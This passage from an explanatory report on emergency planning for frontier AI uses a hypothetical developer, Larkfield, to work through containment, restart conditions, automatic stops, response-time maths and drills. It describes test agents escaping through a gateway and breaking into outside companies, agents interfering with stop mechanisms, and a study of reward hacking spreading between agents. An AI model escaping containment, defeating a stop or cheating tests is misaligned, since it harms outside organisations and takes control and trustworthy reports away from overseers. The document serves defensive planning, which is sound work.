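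**Repairing vulnerable systems.** According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers hit more organisations faster but don't change which weaknesses they exploit. Familiar repairs therefore still work. CISA wants organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates promptly, use logins that resist phishing and give each account as few permissions as possible. Once a flaw is repaired, no copy of a model can exploit it, including copies nobody knows about.

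**Limiting computing power.** A copied model still needs hardware to run on. If one server can run 20 of Larkfield's agents, a thief would need 50 servers to match the 1,000 in Larkfield's test environment. Companies that rent out servers could check who is asking for that many, and cut off a customer who is running a stolen model. This would limit the scale of an attack by most criminals, but it would do much less against a government with its own data centres, or against a small model that runs on an ordinary computer.

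These measures don't fully answer the objection. The protection has to last until people have repaired the systems that a copy could attack, and many small organisations won't manage that quickly. The objection is therefore a strong reason to guard the weights and to think hard before publishing them, since publication permanently gives up most of the actions in the table. (Open weights have an advantage in an emergency too. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep working when a developer withdraws its service.)

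People outside the developer also need to prepare off-site measures in advance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies and governments jointly develop emergency procedures for threats that get past a company's own controls. CISA is also asking potential victims to prepare. Its latest advice calls for faster containment and advance authorisation, according to Eddy (2026) in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

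### Deciding when to restart

The operator of a nuclear plant may downgrade or end a general emergency, but the NRC expects it to consult widely first and make sure that the plant will stay safe. State and local officials decide separately when to lift the protective actions outside the plant and let people go home.

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA includes a practice for recovery, which is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume their activity. Strengthening matters because a developer that restores the old environment also restores the flaw that let the agents out. A developer could turn this practice into four conditions for a restart:

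- Staff know how the agents got out and have closed that route.
- A fresh attempt to get out the same way, and by similar ways, has failed.
- Staff have replaced every credential the agents could have seen.
- Staff have accounted for every agent and every copy of the weights, as far as the logs allow.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because it requires evidence that something doesn't exist. If staff can't meet it, they might still restart a harmless task with fewer permissions, but they shouldn't restore the agents' old access.

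### Larkfield's action column

Larkfield's planners have added actions to each class in their trigger table. Each class includes the actions of the classes below it.

| Class | Actions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Save the logs; pause any agent that tried to get out or that staff can't monitor | Some lost work |
| Alert | Pause all 1,000 test agents | All test work stops |
| Site area emergency | Close the gateway; revoke the agents' credentials; tell affected organisations which passwords to cancel | The test environment stays closed for days |
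| General emergency | Lock up the weights; ask server companies to look for copies; limit the public service to the 40 urgent customers, or suspend it if escaped agents are using it | Up to 3 million people lose the service |

The public service is in the last row because escaped agents might depend on it. An agent on someone else's computer doesn't need its own copy of the weights if it can send requests to Larkfield's service through a stolen customer account. If staff see this in the logs but can't find all the stolen accounts, suspending the service would cut the agent off. If the agent has its own copy, suspending the service wouldn't stop it and would leave the hospitals without the service.

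When the engineer declares a site area emergency at 23:10, she orders all the test agents to pause, closes the gateway and begins revoking their credentials. Larkfield can cancel the keys it issued, but only the two companies that the agents broke into can cancel the passwords the agents used there, so those companies are first on the call list. She leaves the public service running because it is on separate servers and nothing in its logs looks unusual.

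Larkfield's plan also sets out a gradual restart. Once the chief executive and the head of security agree that all four conditions are met, staff will run 10 agents for a day with no internet access, then 100 with access to one outside service. If any of them sets off a trigger, staff will pause them all and start the checks again.

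## Acting when the failure spreads faster than people can decide

Larkfield's engineer paused the agents ten minutes after the phone call, which is fast for one person on a Saturday night, but software can do a lot in ten minutes. Whether people act in time depends on how quickly the failure spreads compared with how quickly they respond. Planners can calculate this, so they can check the common objection that people will always act too late for an AI emergency plan to work.

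### What a delay costs

Suppose a failure spreads from one system to the next, and the number of affected systems doubles every *d* hours. Let *T* be the response time in hours, from the start of the spread until someone stops it, including the time for detection, decision and action. If the failure has reached *N*₀ systems at the start, by the end it will have reached

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*).

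Planners can also turn the formula around. To keep the number of affected systems below a limit *L*, the response can take no longer than

*T* = *d* × log₂(*L*/*N*₀).

For tenfold growth, the logarithm is about 3.3, so people have about 3.3 doubling times to finish the job. The first two cases below are invented, and the third is a real computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines over a network.

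| Case | Doubling time | Response time | Growth by then | Longest response that limits growth to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread, slow response | 6 hours | 24 hours | 16-fold | 20 hours |
| Fast spread, quick response | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 8-fold | 33 minutes |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 40 seconds | 26-fold | 28 seconds |

The failure that doubles every 10 minutes does less damage here than the one that doubles every 6 hours, because only the ratio of response time to doubling time matters. A company can lose control of a slow failure if it waits until the next day to respond, and can contain a fairly fast one if somebody is on duty.

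Shortening the response by one doubling time halves the number of systems affected. If the 30 minutes in the second case consisted of 15 for detection, 10 for the decision and 5 for the action, software that decided instantly would cut growth from 8-fold to 4-fold. Slowing the spread also helps. If a limit on connections raised the doubling time in the first case from 6 hours to 12, the failure would grow 4-fold instead of 16-fold.

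The formula applies only while each affected system helps to affect others and many remain unaffected. It doesn't apply to the agents in Larkfield's planning basis, because each takes one outside action per minute regardless of how many have already been taken. The total therefore rises in a straight line, and the tenth minute of delay adds as many actions as the first. Planners should work out which kind of growth they face before they decide how much to give up for a faster response.

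### Slammer

The Slammer worm is the best evidence that a failure can spread faster than people can respond. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 through computers running Microsoft database software. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (Paxson and Moore) reports that this rate fits roughly the first 40 seconds, so the table stops there. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for network capacity. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, at least 75,000 in all.

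People reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that little else needed. Blocking it relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer already had the worm. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

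The same one-hour response would have been reasonably good against Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes. By the formula, the worm would have grown about threefold in that hour.

Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms as fast as Slammer had to be automatic. That is hard to dispute, but patching the flaw in advance also worked, however fast the worm spread. Microsoft had released a patch in 2002, and the worm couldn't infect computers that had it installed.

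AI agents are likely to spread more slowly than Slammer did, unless what spreads is ordinary software rather than the model. The worm fitted into a single 404-byte message and didn't have to wait for a reply. An AI agent needs a large model behind it and usually takes seconds or minutes over each step, and the weights of a frontier model take far longer to copy.

### How fast AI agents move now

The official warnings of late 2026 are useful evidence of how fast AI agents can work, although they concern agents directed by attackers and not control incidents. The FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), covers one of the attack frameworks that CISA later named. In some cases, attackers went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

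Three hours is enough time for a company that can declare an emergency in 15 minutes, but far too little for one that reads its alerts the next morning. Zurier quotes a security executive who points out that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching overnight. The FBI's figure describes the faster intrusions, not typical ones.

Another case in the alert doesn't fit the doubling formula. Attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained a route into more than 2,250 organisations downstream. Doubling would have taken 11 steps to reach that many, but one supplier provided the route to all of them. A developer's list of affected parties should therefore mark suppliers and customers that connect to many others, because those connections can matter more than the doubling time.

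The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, goes further than the earlier advice. It recommends that organisations configure their core containment actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, to run automatically. Security staff then review what happened and decide what else to do. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order requires it, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) Five days earlier, CISA had advised organisations to name people who may carry out preapproved and tested containment actions. Organisations can follow both recommendations if software takes the urgent steps that cause little disruption and the named people take the more disruptive ones.

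### Bad behaviour that spreads between agents

Failures can also spread among a developer's own agents without any intrusion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. Agents could pass this test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

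In the largest of 17 experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and let each agent see its six neighbours' work from the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time. In the first round after it started, 11 percent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 percent did. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

At that rate, the spread doubles about every two rounds. Vaid measured rounds rather than clock time, but if a round lasted 10 minutes, the spread would double about every 20 minutes, and a developer would have just over an hour to act before it grew tenfold. This estimate is rough, and the growth can't continue at that rate for long, since two more doublings from 30 percent would exceed the whole network.

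Some of the results affect what a developer should do after it catches the first cheat:

- **Rejecting the cheat is a weak defence.** In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Staff should probably remove the work from view as well as reject it.
- **Early warnings help.** When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30. Warnings worked much less well in teams where the shared record had already marked a cheat as accepted.
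- **Fresh agents are safer than resumed ones.** Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

The last result suggests that resuming paused agents from a saved state is risky, because the saved state may restore the bad behavior along with the unfinished work.

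Cheating on a broken test is much less serious than breaking into a company, and the spread isn't inevitable. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every agent in the networks ran on the same OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the smaller experiments, so a developer would have to measure the spread among its own agents. But the study gives a reason to pause an offending agent's neighbours along with it, before anyone has finished investigating.

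### How plants stop without asking anyone

Nuclear plants rely on automatic equipment rather than people to handle the fastest failures, because a surge of power can damage a reactor's fuel within seconds. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When a measurement such as power or pressure crosses a fixed limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets. The rods then fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. Losing electricity also releases the rods, so most faults in the equipment shut the reactor down instead of leaving it running.

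Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand, but its safety doesn't depend on how fast they act. Designers in Britain and Germany generally follow a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must control an accident for the first half hour without human help, because people need that time to work out what has happened.

Chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, each of which has a sensor, a logic unit and a device that acts, usually a valve. If the temperature in a vessel passes its limit, the logic unit might close the valve that feeds it. Engineers keep this equipment separate from the plant's everyday controls so that one fault is less likely to disable both. Speed matters because escaping gas can reach people nearby before any warning does, as it did at Bhopal.

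A trip doesn't end the emergency. Radioactive decay still produces about 6 percent of a reactor's full power just after the control rods drop, so someone has to keep cooling the fuel. AI agents also leave things behind when they stop, such as copied passwords and changes to other people's systems.

At nuclear and chemical plants, equipment stops the process and people decide when to restart it. After a reactor trip, staff find the cause and check that the safety systems worked before managers approve a restart. Larkfield's rule that only the chief executive and the head of security can restart the agents follows the same principle. NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to be able to enforce their planned responses automatically, and after the July incident OpenAI made plans for automatic termination.

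### How often an untested stop fails

A shutdown valve may stay open for years. If it has rusted in place, nobody knows until someone tests it or an accident requires it to close. Engineers measure this risk as the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the device won't work when it is needed.

Let λ be the rate of hidden failures per year and *t* the time between tests, in years. Just after a test, the chance that the device is broken is close to zero. It then rises steadily to about λ × *t* just before the next test. The average is halfway between:

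probability of failure on demand = λ × *t* / 2.

Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02. With a test every year, the probability that the valve is faulty when needed is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1 in 100. The table compares the valve with a software stop for AI agents that develops a hidden fault once a year.

| Time between tests | Valve, one fault in 50 years | Software stop, one fault a year |
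|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 in 20 | 4 in 5 |
| 1 year | 1 in 100 | more than 1 in 3 |
| 1 month | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 24 |
| 1 week | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 104 |

(The short formula works only when λ × *t* is small, so the first two figures for the software stop come from the exact calculation.)

The fault rate for software is a guess, but it is probably higher than a valve's because developers change their systems often. After a move to new servers, for example, the stop command may run without an error but fail to reach half of the agents. If one such fault occurred each year, a developer would have to test the stop every week to match the reliability of a valve that staff test once a year. Each test also has to run from the alarm until the last agent stops, because a test that only confirms that someone sent the command would miss this fault.

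A second device helps less when a single fault can disable both. If staff test two such valves once a year and their faults are independent, both will fail on about 1 demand in 7,500. If one fault in ten disables both valves, both will fail on about 1 demand in 900.

In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey signaled an emergency shutdown, or trip, but both circuit breakers stuck because the same kind of part had failed in each. Either breaker alone should have been able to cut the current. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. The breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed before the restart because an operator had happened to trip the reactor at almost the same moment. The NRC then required plants to have a proper procedure for reviewing every trip. An AI developer should likewise check after each stop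 whether the automatic system worked or an engineer acted first.

### Stopping for nothing

Automatic stops also go off when nothing is wrong. The inequality for declaring an emergency applies here too, with *C* as the cost of a needless stop and *H* as the harm that stopping would avert. Stopping is the better choice when the probability *p* of a real incident satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

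Suppose a needless stop of Larkfield's 1,000 test agents costs $20,000 in lost work, while stopping a real break-in would avert $980,000 of harm. The threshold for stopping the agents is then a break-in probability of 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2 percent. Larkfield would break even with 49 needless stops for each break-in it stopped.

However, this compares stopping now with never stopping. Usually an engineer can check the alarm first and stop the agents a little later, so *H* should include only the harm done while she checks. If the agents would do $80,000 of harm in those 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 20,000 / 100,000, or 20 percent, and an alarm less likely than that to be real can wait until she has checked it. If the damage doubles every few minutes, much more of the $980,000 in harm occurs within the 15 minutes, and the threshold drops towards 2 percent. The case for automation therefore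 depends on how much harm the delay allows, and people can make the decision in a terrible incident that develops slowly.

Stops that affect outsiders need much stronger evidence. If suspending the public service would cost customers $6 million and avert $4 million of harm, Larkfield should do it only when the probability is above 60 percent. No alarm program is likely to provide that much certainty at midnight. Moore and colleagues describe how stops can also do harm in network defence. If Slammer had used a channel that ordinary web traffic depends on, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. The FBI wants organisations to vet suspicious internet addresses before blocking them, because an address that an attacker used last month may now belong to a harmless service. Small operators may not even know what a stop would disrupt. One specialist Zurier interviewed describes someone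 at a water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water.

Plants reduce false shutdowns by requiring sensors to agree. Many reactors have four separate channels for a measurement and shut down automatically only if at least two cross the limit, so one faulty sensor can neither shut down the reactor nor prevent a shutdown. Suppose a developer has three monitors, each of which misses 1 in 10 real incidents and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100. If the developer requires two of them to agree, it will miss about 1 incident in 36 and have a false stop about once in 3,400 days. Both rates are better than a single monitor's, but they assume that the monitors err independently. Three copies of the same AI model reading the same log would tend to make the same mistakes.

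### What stock exchanges do

Stock exchanges also have automatic stops, called circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in US shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. This rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

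A much shorter pause can also help. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

China had a worse experience with the rule it introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. As prices neared a limit, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped, and their selling pushed prices closer to it. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule.

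Frontier developers could copy the short first stage. If an automatic 15-minute pause costs Larkfield $1,000, and the agents would otherwise do $80,000 of harm while the engineer checks, the pause is worth it whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1.25 percent. The pause also lets her investigate without time pressure. Larkfield would need an exception to its restart rule, so that she and a colleague could restart the agents if they can show that the alarm was false.

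The automatic restart is a poor model for AI incidents, though. A market can reopen after 15 minutes because the halt was meant to give traders time to think, and nothing needed repair. An environment that agents have escaped from needs repair before it restarts. A US trading halt also covers every exchange in the country, while a developer's stop doesn't affect its competitors' agents.

### Where the reactor is a poor guide

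The failure-on-demand formula assumes that faults arise at random and have nothing to do with the emergency. This is reasonable for a reactor, whose control rods may stick but can't be jammed deliberately by the reactor itself. A capable agent, however, might interfere with the stop in pursuit of its task, and then the stop would be most likely to fail when the developer needs it most. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in security controls. The formula's result is therefore best read as the minimum chance of failure. Weekly tests will reveal a stop that has decayed, but finding out whether an agent might defeat it requires people to actively try to do so themselves.

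Automatic stops are still useful, but this favours some designs over others. The safest ones work without the agent's cooperation and end its access unless something else maintains it, just as a reactor's control rods fall unless current flows through the magnets holding them. The FBI already recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that have narrow permissions, mainly because attackers steal permanent ones. If a separate system has to renew an agent's credentials every few minutes, a fault in that system will also tend to cut the agent off.

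The monitor is often less reliable than the stop. If the monitor catches 90 percent of real incidents and the stop works 99 percent of the time, together they work in about 89 percent of incidents. Improving the stop to 99.9 percent adds less than one percentage point, while improving the monitor to 95 percent adds about five. NIST, NSA and CISA devote one of their ten practices to validating and securing the monitors, which seems about the right priority.

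An automatic stop also covers only the systems the operator still controls. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers tracked by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. A developer can cut off a reseller once it has identified the account. Against open models, the automatic action has to happen in the systems of the organisations under attack. The FBI's December advice is written for these organisations, but it will do the least for those with no staff to put it into practice.

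### Larkfield's automatic stop

Larkfield's planners let software take urgent actions that do little harm. If the gateway log shows a completed connection to an address outside the 12 permitted services, a program on separate servers pauses all 1,000 test agents. If any agents are still running a minute later, the program closes the gateway and stops renewing their credentials. The emergency director still decides whether to suspend the public service, because the hospitals rely on it.

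When the planners replay the Saturday night on paper, they assume this program isn't yet running. The connections were in the gateway log an hour before the phone rang, but nobody was reading it. By the time the engineer paused the agents at 23:10, 20 of them had taken about 1,400 outside actions. With the program in place and a pause within one minute, they would have taken about 20 actions. She would still have had to find out which organisations the agents had reached and call them, but probably one or two instead of five.

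The worst case in the planning basis stays at 720,000 actions because it excludes active safeguards such as this one. The planners run a full test of the program every Wednesday, with agents working on a harmless task, and record how many seconds pass before the last agent stops.

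## Running drills and exercises

Larkfield's Wednesday test shows whether its software can stop the agents, but not whether the engineer on duty would declare an emergency in time or whether the phone numbers on her list still work. Nuclear and chemical plants check such things by having people practise. In a drill, staff practise one task, such as notifying the county. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would lead the response talk through a scenario together. In a full-scale exercise, they go to their posts and respond to a staged accident with real phones, vehicles and equipment.

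### A nuclear exercise from script to critique

Federal regulations require US nuclear plants to vary the scenarios of their two-yearly exercises. Each eight-year cycle normally contains four exercises, which between them must include:

- an attack on the plant
- an accident with little or no release, in which the public needs no protection
- an accident that starts as a site area or general emergency, or quickly becomes one
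- damage so widespread that staff need their special procedures for losing large parts of the plant
- outside organisations working alongside the plant's own staff

The list includes a minor accident so that players don't learn to expect a general emergency in every exercise. Players who expect one might declare it without reading the gauges carefully.

The plant's planners write the scenario, and the players must not see it. NRC's *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, calls for a package with a timeline of events, the emergency classes they should lead to, the main messages players will receive, and the participants. The NRC keeps the package out of its public records until the exercise is over. About 45 days before the exercise, the planners review the package with FEMA and the NRC's inspectors, who check that it differs enough from other recent exercises.

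The events also have to be physically consistent. If the core melts in the script, radiation readings inside the plant must rise. If a power supply fails, everything that runs on it must stop working. A release can't begin before the failure that causes it, and monitoring teams can't measure the cloud before the wind has carried it to them. Repairs should take about as long as they would in reality, including the time to get a permit and put on protective clothing.

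On the day, controllers run the scenario and evaluators record what the players do. A controller might hand the shift manager a note that a pump has failed, or change a reading on the training simulator. Controllers must not help the players. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), inspectors look for any prompting that could hide a weakness, and a prompted decision may count as a failed one. If an outside organisation isn't taking part, plant staff can play its role over the phone.

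FEMA now grades the state and local responders against "capability targets", which are thresholds of performance, instead of the demonstration criteria it used before. Responders must show, for example, that they can warn the public in time, take the precautions that go with a site area emergency, and identify people who need help to evacuate. Under FEMA's 2019 programme manual, a Level 1 finding was a failure serious enough to cast doubt on whether officials could protect the public, and a Level 2 finding was a failure that did not endanger the public by itself. If responders followed the plan and the plan was wrong, FEMA recorded a plan issue instead.

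After an exercise, the plant has to find its own mistakes. The NRC's inspectors don't disclose the weaknesses they saw until the plant has finished its critique and senior managers have reviewed it. If the plant missed one of those weaknesses, the inspectors assess whether the critique itself was deficient. This is one of the system's best features because it tests whether an operator can learn from an exercise without being told what went wrong.

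The NRC can require another exercise if the players performed too poorly to show that they have kept their key skills. It can also require one if the exercise was a poor test, for instance because the same people had recently practised the same scenario.

Even a well-run exercise is easier than an accident, because players usually know the date and nobody is in danger. The NRC warns its inspectors that one success, perhaps by a single well-drilled team, doesn't necessarily prove that a plant has solved a problem. Smaller drills in the years between full exercises help to spread the practice. The NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996) gave plants more freedom in how they train during those years.

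These requirements could still change, because the NRC's proposed overhaul would also apply to existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### Scoring the decisions

The NRC also tracks a number for each plant, called the drill and exercise performance indicator. It covers three decisions that staff must make quickly: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, and recommending protective actions. Each time a drill, an exercise or a real emergency calls for one of these, it counts as an opportunity. The indicator covers the previous two years:

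indicator = decisions that were correct and on time / opportunities × 100.

Below 90 percent, the NRC increases its oversight of the plant. Take an invented plant with these results:

| Decision | Opportunities | Correct and on time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the emergency | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| Notifying the authorities | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| Recommending protective actions | 16 | 12 | 75% |
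| Total | 96 | 90 | 93.8% |

The plant is well above the threshold, even though its staff got one recommendation in four wrong. Recommendations have little weight in the total because only the worst scenarios call for them, so they come up less often than classifications. When a weakness recurs, the NRC tells inspectors to look at the indicator's components as well as the total.

Exact definitions make the score harder to inflate. A notification counts as successful only if the outside organisations receive at least the emergency class within 15 minutes of the declaration. If they hear late because the plant's phone list was out of date, inspectors treat the delay as a failure to comply. But a plant still writes its own scenarios and scores itself, subject to the inspectors' checks, so it could raise its average by holding many easy drills without getting better at hard decisions.

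### Exercises at chemical plants

Seveso III leaves most of the detail of its three-yearly tests to the member states.

The EPA's accident-prevention rules for American chemical plants are more specific about the type of exercise. Plants in the two stricter of the three programme levels must hold a notification exercise every year, in which staff contact the people on their emergency list and check that the details are right. Those whose own employees would respond to a release must also hold a tabletop exercise at least every three years, with the first due by 21 December 2026. They must also hold field exercises, in which they deploy people and equipment. The EPA's 2024 rule set a minimum of one field exercise every ten years, unless local responders agree in writing that this is impractical.

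The EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 rule. Earlier amendments established the annual notification exercise and the tabletop exercise every three years, so the reconsideration could most directly affect the fixed interval for field exercises.

An AI developer could copy the notification exercise this month. It takes an afternoon, needs no script, and catches a very common problem, where someone on the contact list has changed jobs.

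### Rehearsing across borders

The IAEA organises international exercises called ConvEx ("convention exercises"), which test the arrangements under the two conventions of 1986. The simplest exercises check whether each country's contact point answers a message. The largest, ConvEx-3, simulates a severe emergency and takes place every three to five years.

Romania hosted a ConvEx-3 exercise on 24 and 25 June 2025 that simulated an accident at its Cernavodă nuclear plant. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part over 36 hours. The organisers had added two elements since the previous exercise, which the United Arab Emirates hosted in 2021: Romania worked with Bulgaria and Moldova to align their protective measures, and officials practised public communication on a simulated social media platform.

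Both additions deal with a problem that a plant can't discover by itself. If one government tells people to shelter and its neighbour tells people a few miles away to leave, the public will see both messages within minutes and may trust neither. The same could happen in an AI incident if one country told hospitals to disconnect from a model and another said the model was safe.

Governments preparing for AI incidents could start with the simplest ConvEx level. For example, the United States and China could test their new channel for AI incidents by each sending a message at an unannounced time and measuring how long the other takes to reply.

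### Whether practice improves the real response

Regulators require exercises largely because they seem obviously useful, but the evidence for them is thinner than one might expect. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed the published research and found that exercises tend to improve participants' knowledge and confidence and to expose gaps in plans. Few studies followed participants into a real emergency. Confidence is a weak measure because a badly designed exercise can leave people confident but mistaken.

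Large emergencies are too rare for a good comparison, so better evidence comes from smaller ones that happen every week, such as those in maternity wards. Draycott and colleagues (2006) studied a hospital in Bristol, England, that began training all its maternity staff for emergencies once a year. Among 19,460 births, brain injuries linked to a lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 per 10,000 before the training to 13.6 afterwards. Two years later, the same group reported that among babies whose shoulder got stuck during birth, the share injured had fallen from 9.3 percent to 2.3 percent.

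These are large improvements in real emergencies, but the studies compared one hospital with its own past, and other things may also have changed. Fransen and colleagues (2017) ran a stricter test in the Netherlands, randomly choosing which of 24 maternity units would send their teams for a single day of training in a simulation centre. Serious complications then occurred in about 2 percent of births in both groups, but injuries from stuck shoulders became rarer in the trained units.

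One plausible reading is that practice helps most with a specific task that staff repeat, and that a single day of practice does little for emergencies in general. A randomised trial by Anderson and colleagues (2019) supports the point about repetition. The researchers assigned people to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at different intervals and tested them after a year. Of those who practised monthly, 58 percent performed CPR excellently, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months, 21 percent every six months, and 15 percent once a year.

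CPR is a physical skill, and declaring an emergency is mostly a matter of judgment, so these percentages won't apply in a control room. But they suggest that an exercise every two years can't keep people's skills fresh by itself. Its main value is finding faults that short drills miss, such as two teams that each think the other is making a call. It can miss faults too, since Japan had held nuclear emergency exercises for years before Fukushima.

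### What a clean record proves

An operator that has never failed a drill may still fail fairly often. Suppose each drill has the same probability *p* of failure and the drills are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* drills is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

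*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is a 95 percent upper confidence bound, meaning that if the true failure rate were higher, a record this long with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The approximation is poor for very small *n*, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Drills without a failure | Example | Failure rate could be as high as |
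|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full exercises over eight years | 53% |
| 10 | Monthly drills for most of a year | 26% |
| 52 | Weekly drills for a year | 5.6% |
| 300 | Weekly drills for almost six years | 1% |

Four flawless exercises are therefore consistent with a plant that would fail half the time. This doesn't mean that the plant is that bad, only that four results can't rule it out. (If one drill in the series fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.)

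Under this rule, a developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a stop fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. That would take 58 years of weekly tests, or 300 days if software ran the test ten times a day. People can't build up a record that long, so a developer has to judge them partly on how they decide, and not only on how often they pass.

Both assumptions behind the formula also tend to make the operator look better prepared than it is. Fifty-two drills with the same scenario and the same engineer aren't independent, and may provide little more evidence than one drill. The failure rate may be lower in drills than in real emergencies, which tend to happen when staff are tired and unprepared. AI agents may also behave better in a drill than in use.

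### Exercises for AI incidents so far

NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. All four belong in the drills, since a company that practises only the shutdown won't find out whether it can warn anyone. But the agencies don't say how often to run the drills or what counts as passing. They also want developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators, which matters more for AI companies than for nuclear plants, which the NRC and FEMA already monitor.

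Under the guidance, developers should have both humans and AI systems attack their controls to test them, but should use AI systems only where an agent that goes beyond its task couldn't harm critical systems. Otherwise, the test could cause a real emergency.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, the first in June with more than 50 specialists and the second in September with about 150. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* describes an exercise from this work. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the FBI and the NSA took part to help write a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which CISA published in January 2025. The exercises let companies and officials meet before a crisis, but they are weak evidence of readiness now, because AI agents have become far more capable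 since then.

In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs tabletop exercises on other kinds of AI failure. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool after people have used it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. In-Q-Tel believes few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures.

A NIST workshop in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, also covered gaps in preparedness. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists possible next steps for the agency, including new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents and an update of its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

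Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the public and political backlash that would follow a catastrophe. They expected a cyberattack, most likely one that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning included testing worst-case scenarios but concentrated on educating members of Congress, who would write the laws afterwards. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

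OpenAI told Curi that it holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

It's reasonable for a company to practise dealing with the public and politicians, and nuclear exercises also test the centre that informs the press. But a nuclear plant has to practise protecting people in the same exercise, and an executive who expects a disaster within a year should care at least as much about whether the night shift can stop it. OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise, and it's unclear whether anyone has to stop a group of agents against the clock or phone a company whose systems the agents have entered. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing its scenarios after use, along with the findings and how long staff took to respond.

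Governments have done only a little more in public. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders. To earn that rating, a country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since the start of 2024 and also have sharing agreements or joint warnings. A few other countries may have joined such an exercise but lacked the agreements or warnings.

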